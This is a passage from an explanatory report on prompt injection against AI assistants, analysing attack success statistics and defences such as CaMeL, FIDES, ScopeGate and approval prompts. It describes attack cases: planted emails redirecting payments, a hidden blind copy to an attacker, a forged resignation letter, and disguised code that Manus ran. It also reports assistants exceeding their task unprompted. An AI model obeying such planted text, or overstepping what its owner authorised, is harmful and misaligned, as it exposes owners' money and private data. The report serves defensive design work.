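| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts aren't independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one scenario out of 30, and that no attempt ever works in the other 29. The average success rate for one attempt is then 6% / 30 = 0.2%. In the weak scenario, at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds 60% of the time, so the average across all 30 scenarios is 60% / 30 = 2.0%. These invented numbers reproduce both figures for Opus 5.

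A persistent attacker therefore gains less on average than the formula predicts, but the few owners who have the weak set-up face a 6% risk from each attempt and have no easy way of knowing it. Opus 5's coding results show the same pattern. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios.

### One text and many assistants

An attacker can also put one text where many assistants will read it. If 100,000 assistants read a hostile web page and the attack has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against each, the expected number of successes is 100,000 × 0.002 = 200. Anthropic notes that one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, and that the attacker doesn't have to choose the victims.

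The expected number is 200 whether or not the assistants fail independently, but independence affects how far the actual number may be from 200. If they did fail independently, the total would almost always be between about 160 and 240. In practice, many of the assistants run the same model, so most texts might work on almost none of them, while a few work on thousands.

An attacker can find out which kind of text they have by trying it on their own account first. When the competition's organizers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models in the same scenarios, at least half worked again. An attacker who tests first should therefore expect a success rate against owners with the same model and a similar set-up that is much closer to 50% than to 0.2%, which is the rate for an attempt picked at random from a test set.

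### One assistant over a year

The same formula gives a rough yearly risk for one owner. Suppose the example assistant, which reads its owner's mail, invitations, documents and web pages, encounters 20 hostile items a year. If each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^20 = 3.9%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If the 20 items come from a single campaign, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the yearly risk will be lower than if they were independent. At 0.2% each, the yearly risk can't be higher than 20 × 0.2% = 4.0%, however the items are related. To keep it below 1%, the attack success rate would have to be about 0.05% per item, or one in 2,000.

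The figure of 20 hostile items a year is an assumption, and published success rates can't confirm it. They measure how often attacks work once a model has read them, but the yearly risk also depends on how many arrive. If the owner encountered 200 a year, the risk would be 33% even if each had only a 0.2% chance of success. A designer who knows little about how many will arrive should repeat the calculation with several values and see whether the decision changes.

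### When a test finds no successes

In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If attackers could beat the system in a share p of all scenarios of this kind, the chance of finding no successes in a sample of 129 would be (1 − p)^129. If p were 2.3%, the system would still pass the test without a failure one time in 20.

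The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After zero successes in n independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is about 3 / n. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. This limit is safer than the 0.23% that comes from counting all 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts at each scenario have too much in common to count as separate trials.

The rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case where they didn't. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Applied to the 72 scenarios, the rule would allow a true rate of up to about 4%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically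 for this system, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

Rehberger's sample was too small to give a reliable percentage, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 60%. The 72 scenarios didn't include his kind of attack. His web page never asked the model to do anything harmful, so a test made up of planted orders would probably have missed it. Repeating the same 72 scenarios more times would have made the zero success rate look more certain without bringing the estimate any closer to his result.

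### Old tests and new attacks

Fixed sets of attacks become less informative as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's earlier benchmarks because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. It also warns that a model may resist known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025), which studied attackers who adapt their methods to a defence. Dziemian and colleagues also cite it, and say such attacks can easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

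Some of the newer tests do include attackers who adapt. For the coding results above, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that repeatedly improves its attacks based on what works. However, Shade had refined these attacks against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran them against Opus 5. An attacker who refined attacks against Opus 5 itself might exceed the 0.56% success rate. In the computer-use test, by contrast, the attacker optimized directly against the test scenarios. Anthropic had also let outsiders attack some earlier models in a live contest with rewards, but it was still preparing the Opus 5 contest when it published the system card.

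People keep finding new attacks when someone pays them to look. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for new ways to break leading companies' models, more than seven times the sum in the earlier competition. By Gray Swan's count, attackers in a November contest succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant, which was again Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These aren't purely injection rates, because Gray Swan's contests also collect attempts by users to get forbidden answers. At 11.4% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 84% of the time, which is much closer to the tracker's 94.3%.

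Another weakness of developers' own tests is that the developer chooses what to measure and what to publish. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results, including unflattering ones such as the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but outsiders can't rerun its private browser test. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the time of Opus 4.8 and found that they used different injection tests, so buyers couldn't compare the percentages directly.

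Gray Swan is more independent, though not completely. It sells testing to AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last in the injection results, which is some evidence that this is true.

These tests also focus on planted instructions. Forged data succeeded far more often in the tests by Choi and colleagues, so a designer shouldn't use the rates for planted instructions to estimate how often, say, a false account number in an invoice would succeed.

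### Is the problem nearly solved?

There is good evidence that attacks are becoming less likely to succeed. Without safeguards, the success rate fell more than eightfold in the browser and more than twelvefold in coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5, released in July. Safeguards reduced it further. Google's newest models have reached a similar level on a test that Google doesn't run, so the improvement isn't limited to one company or its choice of benchmark. The tests are also harsher than real conditions in some ways, because real attackers seldom know an assistant's exact set-up and may be noticed after many failed attempts.

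But the low rates apply to particular models and conditions. An open model that someone runs on her own computer may be compromised within 15 attacks 94% of the time, and it lacks the filters that a commercial service adds. Even on a well-protected system with a reported success rate of zero, Rehberger succeeded in most attempts by using an unfamiliar kind of attack.

"Nearly solved" is a fair description when the developer already knows the attack text and the target is one of the best models with its safeguards on. A designer can reasonably start from a success rate of 0.2% or less in that case. If a capable person is likely to target the owner specifically, it is wiser to assume that an attempt will eventually succeed and to base the assistant's permissions on what the owner would lose. She could probably accept a small yearly chance of a false calendar entry, which she can delete, but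 might not accept the same chance of her medical letters reaching a stranger.

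## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Some attack will probably succeed eventually, so a designer has to limit what it can do. Removing a tool relies least on the model's judgment, because no text can make an assistant use a tool it doesn't have. If the assistant keeps its tools, ordinary software has to decide when the assistant may use them, though most designs of this kind still rely on a model for part of the work.

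Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can't replace such software. They reason that if a model separates commands from data only by what it has learned about text, some text will always have a chance of fooling it. They want a deterministic check between the model and its tools, one that uses no language model and always gives the same answer to the same input. Hostile text could then change what the model suggests but couldn't cause a forbidden action.

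Bhattarai and Vu's proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that outsiders can forge any marker of where text in the model's input came from. The special tokens that separate messages are arguably an exception, but models don't reliably follow them, so the conclusion still holds in practice. As Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge, the conclusion covers only forbidden actions, so an assistant that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

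### Removing tools

The example assistant has four sources and five sinks, which make 20 pairs. Suppose any session that reads imported content has no tools for sending email, changing files or writing to memory. This removes three sinks for each source, or 12 pairs. Suppose also that ordinary code lets the session fetch only addresses that exactly match ones the owner typed. An attacker then cannot use imported text to choose an address or add private data to one, which removes four more pairs.

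20 − 12 − 4 = 4

In the remaining four pairs, an email, invitation, document or web page influences the answer to the owner.

The restriction has to last as long as the imported text stays in the context. The hostile invitation that opened an apartment's windows took effect only when the owner later said "thanks", so the tools should not be restored as soon as the assistant finishes its summary. A designer should restore them in a fresh session that doesn't include the old text.

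The count also depends on the interface not loading remote images in the answer. If it did, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, any of the four sources could make the model put private data in an image address, and there would be eight pairs again. Some messaging apps also fetch a preview of every link, which can leak data in the same way before anyone clicks.

The assistant can write a morning summary just as well under these rules, but it can't follow links or put an invitation in the calendar. A false summary can still deceive the owner.

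A less drastic approach is to ask the model which tools a request needs and remove the others before it reads anything from outside. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this "tool filter" on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The attacker can't influence a choice the model makes before reading the hostile text. But if the owner's task requires the payment tool, the attacker can still try to use it.

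### Separating reading from acting

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives imported content. A second, quarantined model reads the imported content and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a named variable and gives the planning model only the name.

For example, suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben. The planning model has the emails loaded into one variable, then has the quarantined model summarize them into a second. It then directs the mail tool to send the second variable's contents to Ben. A hostile email can make the summary false or empty, but it can't change the recipient because the planning model took Ben's name from the owner's request. This design is stricter than OpenClaw's reader agent, whose summary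 the main assistant reads.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL as a concrete version of the pattern. CaMeL adds labels and a check on every tool call. It works in five steps.

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no imported content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
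3. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, such as a meeting time, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. It might refuse, for instance, to email a document to someone who may not read it.

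CaMeL sets out the assistant's plan as a program before the assistant opens a hostile email, so the attacker can't add a step. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended assistant.

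The labels are needed to stop forged data, which contains no instructions. Choi and colleagues found that separating the two models without labels didn't stop such attacks. With CaMeL's normal labels, 23.1% of the attempts succeeded, and only its strict mode stopped them all. Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which a value affects what the program does next without being copied anywhere.

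Implicit flows can also leak secrets. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system. In one, the attacker causes an error in the program, and anyone who can see whether the next step ran learns something about the private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and plain conditions.

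An assistant that delegates work to other agents needs the same separation in what it sends them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an extension called multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another. Otherwise, the second agent's planning model could treat a stranger's words as instructions.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

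Information-flow control labels data, carries the labels through each step of a computation, and checks them before an action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to apply it to AI agents. FIDES keeps separate labels for integrity, which Biba's rules protect, and secrecy, which Bell and LaPadula's rules protect.

A result is trusted only if everything that went into it is trusted. For secrecy, a label can list the people who may read a piece of data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text derived from both:

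{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may proceed only if trusted data determined both the choice of tool and its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under these rules, as under the low-water-mark policy, an ordinary assistant loses most of its useful tools as soon as it reads a stranger's email. FIDES avoids this by hiding only the fields that would lower the context's trust. For example, the planning model might see an email's trusted fields and a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model examine the contents.

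Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text. If the owner asks the assistant to add any meeting requested in her latest emails to the calendar, the plan depends on whether the emails contain such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no and show that answer to the planner. This gives the sender at most one bit of influence over the plan, which is too little to carry a planted instruction. A second query extracts the date and time into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without being shown to the planner.

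Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary planner, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. It also shows how many attacks succeeded in separate runs, excluding misjudged cases that the researchers removed by hand.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
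| Ordinary planner, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The ordinary planner's average completion rate across the four groups fell from 84% to 42% when it had to obey the checks, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding text in variables wasn't enough for security by itself. With the checks switched off, FIDES allowed 21 successful attacks, about as many as the tool filter, because the planner could still open a variable and read the hostile text.

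Some tasks are lost because GPT-4o has difficulty with variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably lose fewer tasks for this reason. But a better model won't recover the tasks that the rules are meant to block, such as the many banking tasks that require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted.

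FIDES doesn't try to prevent every implicit flow. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls may still infer a little about the private data that led to those calls. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing this completely would require the system to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something private.

### One request: "pay the invoice in this email"

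Suppose the example assistant gains a payment tool, and its owner asks it to pay the invoice in an email she has selected. A system that follows the rules strictly would process the request like this.

1. The owner's request is trusted. From it, the planner decides to read the email, find the account number and amount, and make a payment.
2. The mail tool returns the email. The software labels the body as untrusted and hides it in a variable.
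3. The quarantined model extracts an account number and an amount. Both go into new variables and remain untrusted, since they came from the body.
4. The planner, which has read neither value, proposes a payment with the two variables as arguments.
5. The policy check finds that the choice of the payment tool is trusted but the account number and amount are not. It stops the payment.

The system has to stop here because the only account number it has comes from the person who wrote the email. It stops at the same point for an honest plumber's invoice as for a forged one, because both receive the same labels. The check establishes only that nobody the owner trusts has supplied the account number, not that the invoice is fraudulent.

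Limiting the length or format of the answer, as FIDES does with yes-or-no questions, wouldn't help. An attacker could redirect the money with just an eight-digit account number, which is about 27 bits, far too little to hold a planted instruction.

The payment could proceed if the account number came from somewhere else. If the owner has saved the plumber's details, the quarantined model could choose a name from her list of suppliers, and ordinary code could look up the account. The worst likely result would then be a payment to the wrong supplier on her list, and a limit on the amount would reduce that loss. Alternatively, someone with authority, usually the owner, could approve the untrusted value for this one purpose, which specialists call endorsement. This approval is only useful if that person can recognize a false number.

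A looser policy would let the payment through. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their tests don't check a tool's arguments. This may be reasonable for the text of a message, since the owner may want to send someone a summary of a stranger's email. For a payment, it would let the stranger choose the account even though the planner had never read the invoice. The zero in the table therefore doesn't show that FIDES would stop a false account number under the same policies.

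### Permitted tools and authorized arguments

Many products limit their assistants to a list of permitted tools. In the invoice example, the list would have to include the payment tool because the owner asked for a payment, but it wouldn't restrict which account receives the money. Checking the account number's format wouldn't help either, because an attacker's account number has the same format as any other.

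Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to check the arguments in tool calls. It checks that the tool is on the allowed list, each restricted value is in an approved set, the amount is within a limit, and the call includes any key required to prevent the same request from running twice. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. In a simulated payment service, two inexpensive models each attempted a fraudulent payment in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

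The approved values must never come from a model. If the assistant could add accounts to the approved set, an email that got it to pay a stranger could also get it to approve the stranger's account. An early version of ScopeGate also had an ordinary programming error. It accepted "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because it checked only whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for "not a number". Deterministic checks can contain such mistakes, but a programmer who finds one can fix it for every future request, whereas a model trained to resist one attack may still fail against a variant.

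Fixed lists work for payments to known suppliers, but not for an owner who often writes to new people, since no list made in advance would include them. Surapani and colleagues suggest checking whether the owner delegated the authority for each tool call and whether the content that prompted the call was allowed to prompt it. The assistant could then use a new address if the owner typed it, but not if it came from a web page.

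The second question is hard to answer with a control that a developer adds to an existing assistant from outside. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such a control has access only to the tools' inputs and outputs. If the model reads an address in an email and later writes it into a tool call, the control can't monitor the reasoning in between. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this problem by keeping the value in a labelled variable throughout, so a developer has to build the assistant around them.

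### Attacks designed for the defence

AgentDojo's attacks existed before most of these defences, so Narisetty and colleagues designed a new attack for Progent, which enforces rules about the tools and arguments a task may use. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them from the owner's request and can loosen them during the task. Their attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine part of the work.

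Progent reduced the attack's success rate from about 26% to about 4%, and the attack designed against it did no better. But the milder wording of that second attack probably also made it less effective at misleading the assistant, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The researchers, whose company builds security tools on the same principle, tested one small open model and one attack template. Under the standard attack, the assistant completed 27% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

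*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a stronger attacker, a language model that repeatedly rewrote each planted text. Its only information about the target was how often earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the PIGuard filter had stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the rewritten ones succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Against Progent they succeeded in 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a design that tracks where data came from, provided its policies are correct.

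Ma and colleagues also sorted the owner's requests by how much they left to outside content. Some requests name the action and all its details, some leave a detail to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), and some leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of open requests, and on 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. Filters fail most often on open requests, because the attacker's text can look like an ordinary item on a list. Progent kept the attack's success rate to 11% or less for every kind of request, since it often permits only reading tools when the request doesn't name an action.

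Adopting only part of a design can lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of CaMeL and Progent for assistants that type commands into a computer, and neither measurably improved security. The CaMeL adaptation checked commands against a policy derived only from the owner's request, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, so the result is evidence against adding a single check to an ordinary assistant, not against CaMeL itself.

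### Checking what leaves

When an assistant has private data and internet access, a check on outgoing requests can stop a theft even after the model has been tricked into attempting it. OpenAI's Safe Url does this by blocking requests that could leak private data or asking the user to confirm them.

OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

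Safe Url doesn't require the model to recognize an attack, but its software has to detect the private information. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often it does. A check that only searches addresses for private text would miss information leaked through the choice of page. For example, an attacker could put up 1,000 harmless-looking pages and persuade the assistant to open the one matching three digits of an account number. The address would contain nothing private, but the attacker could work out the digits from the server's log. Allowing only addresses that the owner typed would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer follow links.

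### Is such an assistant still useful?

People want an assistant to deal with things they haven't read, and the strictest designs are worst at this. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on open-ended tasks in which the next step depends on what the assistant finds. According to *DRIFT* (2025), CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Some of the same researchers developed both the test and DRIFT, which is a rival defence to CaMeL. An owner whose assistant never finishes anything will probably switch to an unprotected one.

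Part of the loss comes from crude labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted everywhere if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so one hostile email body made all email bodies untrusted. A real assistant could make exceptions. If the owner wrote a to-do list or a file of payment instructions herself and nobody else can edit it, it isn't imported content, and the assistant can follow it. Each exception needs a reliable record of who wrote the file.

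Better planning reduces how much security rules disrupt an assistant's work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES that is given the labels and rules in advance, so it can look for a plan that satisfies them. It completed at least about as many tasks as FIDES while requiring human approval less often. When a rule has already blocked a step, the software in *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue, such as meeting a missing precondition. Any permission it obtains covers only that one call.

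Cost is a separate obstacle. For assistants that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a design based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES. The FIDES version sends the whole history back to the planner at every step, while the CaMeL version plans once. Few owners would pay thirty times as much for routine work, but Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient.

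An assistant can use different designs for different requests, so the objection is right only about using a single strict design for everything. The example assistant could summarize the morning's mail in a session where it can't take actions. When its owner names an action and all its details, the planner doesn't need to read strangers' text, so strict rules limit the assistant's usefulness only slightly. For a request that leaves a detail open, such as the invoice, the assistant could look the detail up in her own records and stop if it isn't there. If she asks it to do whatever an email requests, it could list the proposed actions without carrying them out.

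Requests of this last kind would be somewhat less convenient for her, and better models won't fully fix that, because a stranger would be choosing what her assistant does.

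## Asking the owner to approve actions

When a rule stops an action, the owner is the natural person to decide whether it should go ahead. She knows what she asked for, and the designer already trusts her to do as she likes with her own accounts. If she examines a payment that a stranger suggested and agrees to it, it becomes her decision.

Asking the owner to approve actions can work very well when the owner is unlikely to approve the harmful action by mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found while testing the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office message, but a planted email made the agent send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. After an update, the agent noticed the planted instruction and asked the user what to do.

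Most harmful actions look ordinary. Approval can stop them only if the assistant asks the owner first and she sees the action that will really run, understands what it will do, and gets few enough requests to pay attention to each. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial assistants in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no approval settings and opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to open it outside that browser. Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model decide whether to ask, and Claude created an email draft without asking.

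### Requests written by the assistant

In many products, the assistant itself describes the action it proposes, so a misled assistant can write a misleading approval request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to email a report to their boss. The hijacked assistant adds a blind copy to the attacker and truthfully describes everything about the email except that copy.

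Fifteen current language models acted as approvers for this request. All 15 approved it when they read the assistant's description, and all 15 refused it when they read a card that ordinary software had made from the actual tool call. Across all the attacks in the test, the models refused 30% from the description and 98% from the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text for the messages. An owner can't object to a recipient that the description leaves out, but no people took part in the test, so these figures don't show how often an owner would catch an attack.

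The assistant's own explanation can undo the benefit of an accurate card. In AgentDojo's simulated tasks, attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only that explanation. Adding the card cut the rate to 3% for a simulated approver who compared the action with the task. For one who believed the assistant's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the rate stayed at 54% with the card, and removing the explanation cut it to 5%.

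The system also needs to ensure that any approval comes from the owner. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, a non-owner writing in the same conversation.

Even accurate details in an approval request may not be enough for the owner to spot an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted note makes the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The assistant then asks for approval to send the report. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

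Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
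| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The improvement from the third row to the fourth could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an owner whose last hundred requests were all harmless.

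### Stretching one approval to cover more

An owner who agrees to a task hasn't agreed to every step the assistant might take to finish it. If she says "deal with my inbox" and approves a reply to her dentist, she hasn't approved attaching her insurance records to it.

Software that judges consent makes this mistake as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model reviewing Claude's actions in this mode let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but had taken something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

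An approval can also cover more than the owner intended if it applies to a tool or a whole session. A hijacked assistant can then get approval for one action and run another. Kodathala and colleagues found that such substitutions always succeeded against approvals that didn't name the exact action, and never against those that did. They also checked whether the software frameworks that developers use to run agents let an action be changed after the user has approved it. Four of the eight they could test did.

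In a simulation of a careless approver, an "Allow similar actions" button raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later requests.

### Habit

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure from the company was 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more critically than the sixtieth command of the afternoon. (People may of course reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.)

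Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is not reassuring, and an owner may be no more attentive at the end of a working day.

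Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

People outside the software industry have similar difficulties. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. In seven of these, the assistant went beyond the task on its own initiative, with no attacker involved. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved these seven 40% of the time. Some of the seven were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight,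 but about a third of these participants also let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They still reported a high sense of control. A "never" rule worked better because it didn't depend on anyone paying attention later.

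An attacker can exploit the owner's habit of approving requests by making the assistant ask repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues found that this always worked against a simulated approver when the number of requests was unlimited, and worked 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited.

### Warnings after the act

Manus is an AI agent that people can connect to Gmail and other services. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described how researchers at Salt Labs tested it with hostile emails. Manus recognized a simple hidden instruction and told the owner about it. The researchers then disguised their text, and Manus ran it as program code while trying to decode it. Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. The test code was harmless, and the attack no longer works.

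A late warning still lets the owner change passwords or alert her contacts, but not refuse the action. The Manus case also shows how a designer can request approval at the wrong step. Decoding an email looks like part of reading it, so a designer can easily let an assistant do it without permission. If decoding can run a stranger's code, it belongs on the list of sinks.

### Sixty prompts or three

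Suppose the example assistant's owner is willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals. If the assistant asks her 60 times a day, she has 600 / 60 = 10 seconds for each request. If it asks three times, she has 200 seconds for each.

Ten seconds is less than the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent on the shortest prompt, and they approved more than half of the unsafe requests with that prompt. They typically spent 33.2 seconds on the most helpful prompt. At that rate, three requests would take the owner under two minutes, but 60 would take 33 minutes, which she probably won't spend. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds on each of their 18 requests.

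The number of requests also affects what the owner learns to expect. If one of 60 requests in a day is hostile, an owner who approves everything without reading is right 59 times, so she gets little sign that her habit is dangerous. If there were only three requests and one was hostile, she would be wrong a third of the time.

Suppose the assistant asks the owner to approve 60 actions: opening 25 emails and documents, loading 15 web pages, changing 12 files, adding five private calendar entries and sending three emails. Reading needs no approval. Ordinary code can allow only web addresses that the owner typed, save the earlier version of each file, and make calendar entries easy to delete, so those actions don't need approval either. She then has to approve only the three outgoing emails.

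Fewer requests don't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's study, a model handled routine actions for a third group and referred only ten to them for approval. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each request but approved 46% of the excessive actions, no better than the group with 18 requests. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Designers therefore have to improve the requests as well as reduce their number.

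### Designing the request

An assistant should ask for approval only at sinks, and only when ordinary software can't decide whether to allow the action. Safe Url partly follows this rule, since it asks only when it detects that private information may be about to be sent out. The request should also come before the harmful step, while the owner can still stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

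Ordinary software should write the approval request directly from the tool call. For an email, the request should show every recipient, including blind copies, along with the full text, the attachments and where their contents came from. Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing the user's original instruction word for word. If the software can't trace where a file's contents came from, it should tell the owner and not treat the missing information as a sign that the file is safe. It is best to leave out the assistant's explanation.

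Each approval should cover one exact action, once, and expire if unused. European payment rules already work this way. The code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee she saw, and changing either cancels it. The same rule would stop an assistant from changing a recipient after the owner has agreed.

Where possible, designers should let the owner undo actions instead of asking her to approve them. Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse the changes. A personal assistant could similarly move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. The owner can undo an action only if she knows about it, and an attacker may make the assistant omit it from its reply, as participants did in Gray Swan's competition. Ordinary software should therefore record the changes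 and show them to her.

OpenClaw's approvals for commands follow some of these rules. According to OpenClaw, an approval applies to the exact request and, as far as possible, to the local file the command uses. But the approval can't account for everything a program may load once it starts, so an owner who approves a script may also be approving code she hasn't seen. The developers call these approvals "guardrails for operator intent" and recommend sandboxes and separate machines for strong isolation. Using both is sensible because an approval records what the owner wanted, and a sandbox limits the damage if she was wrong about what she approved.

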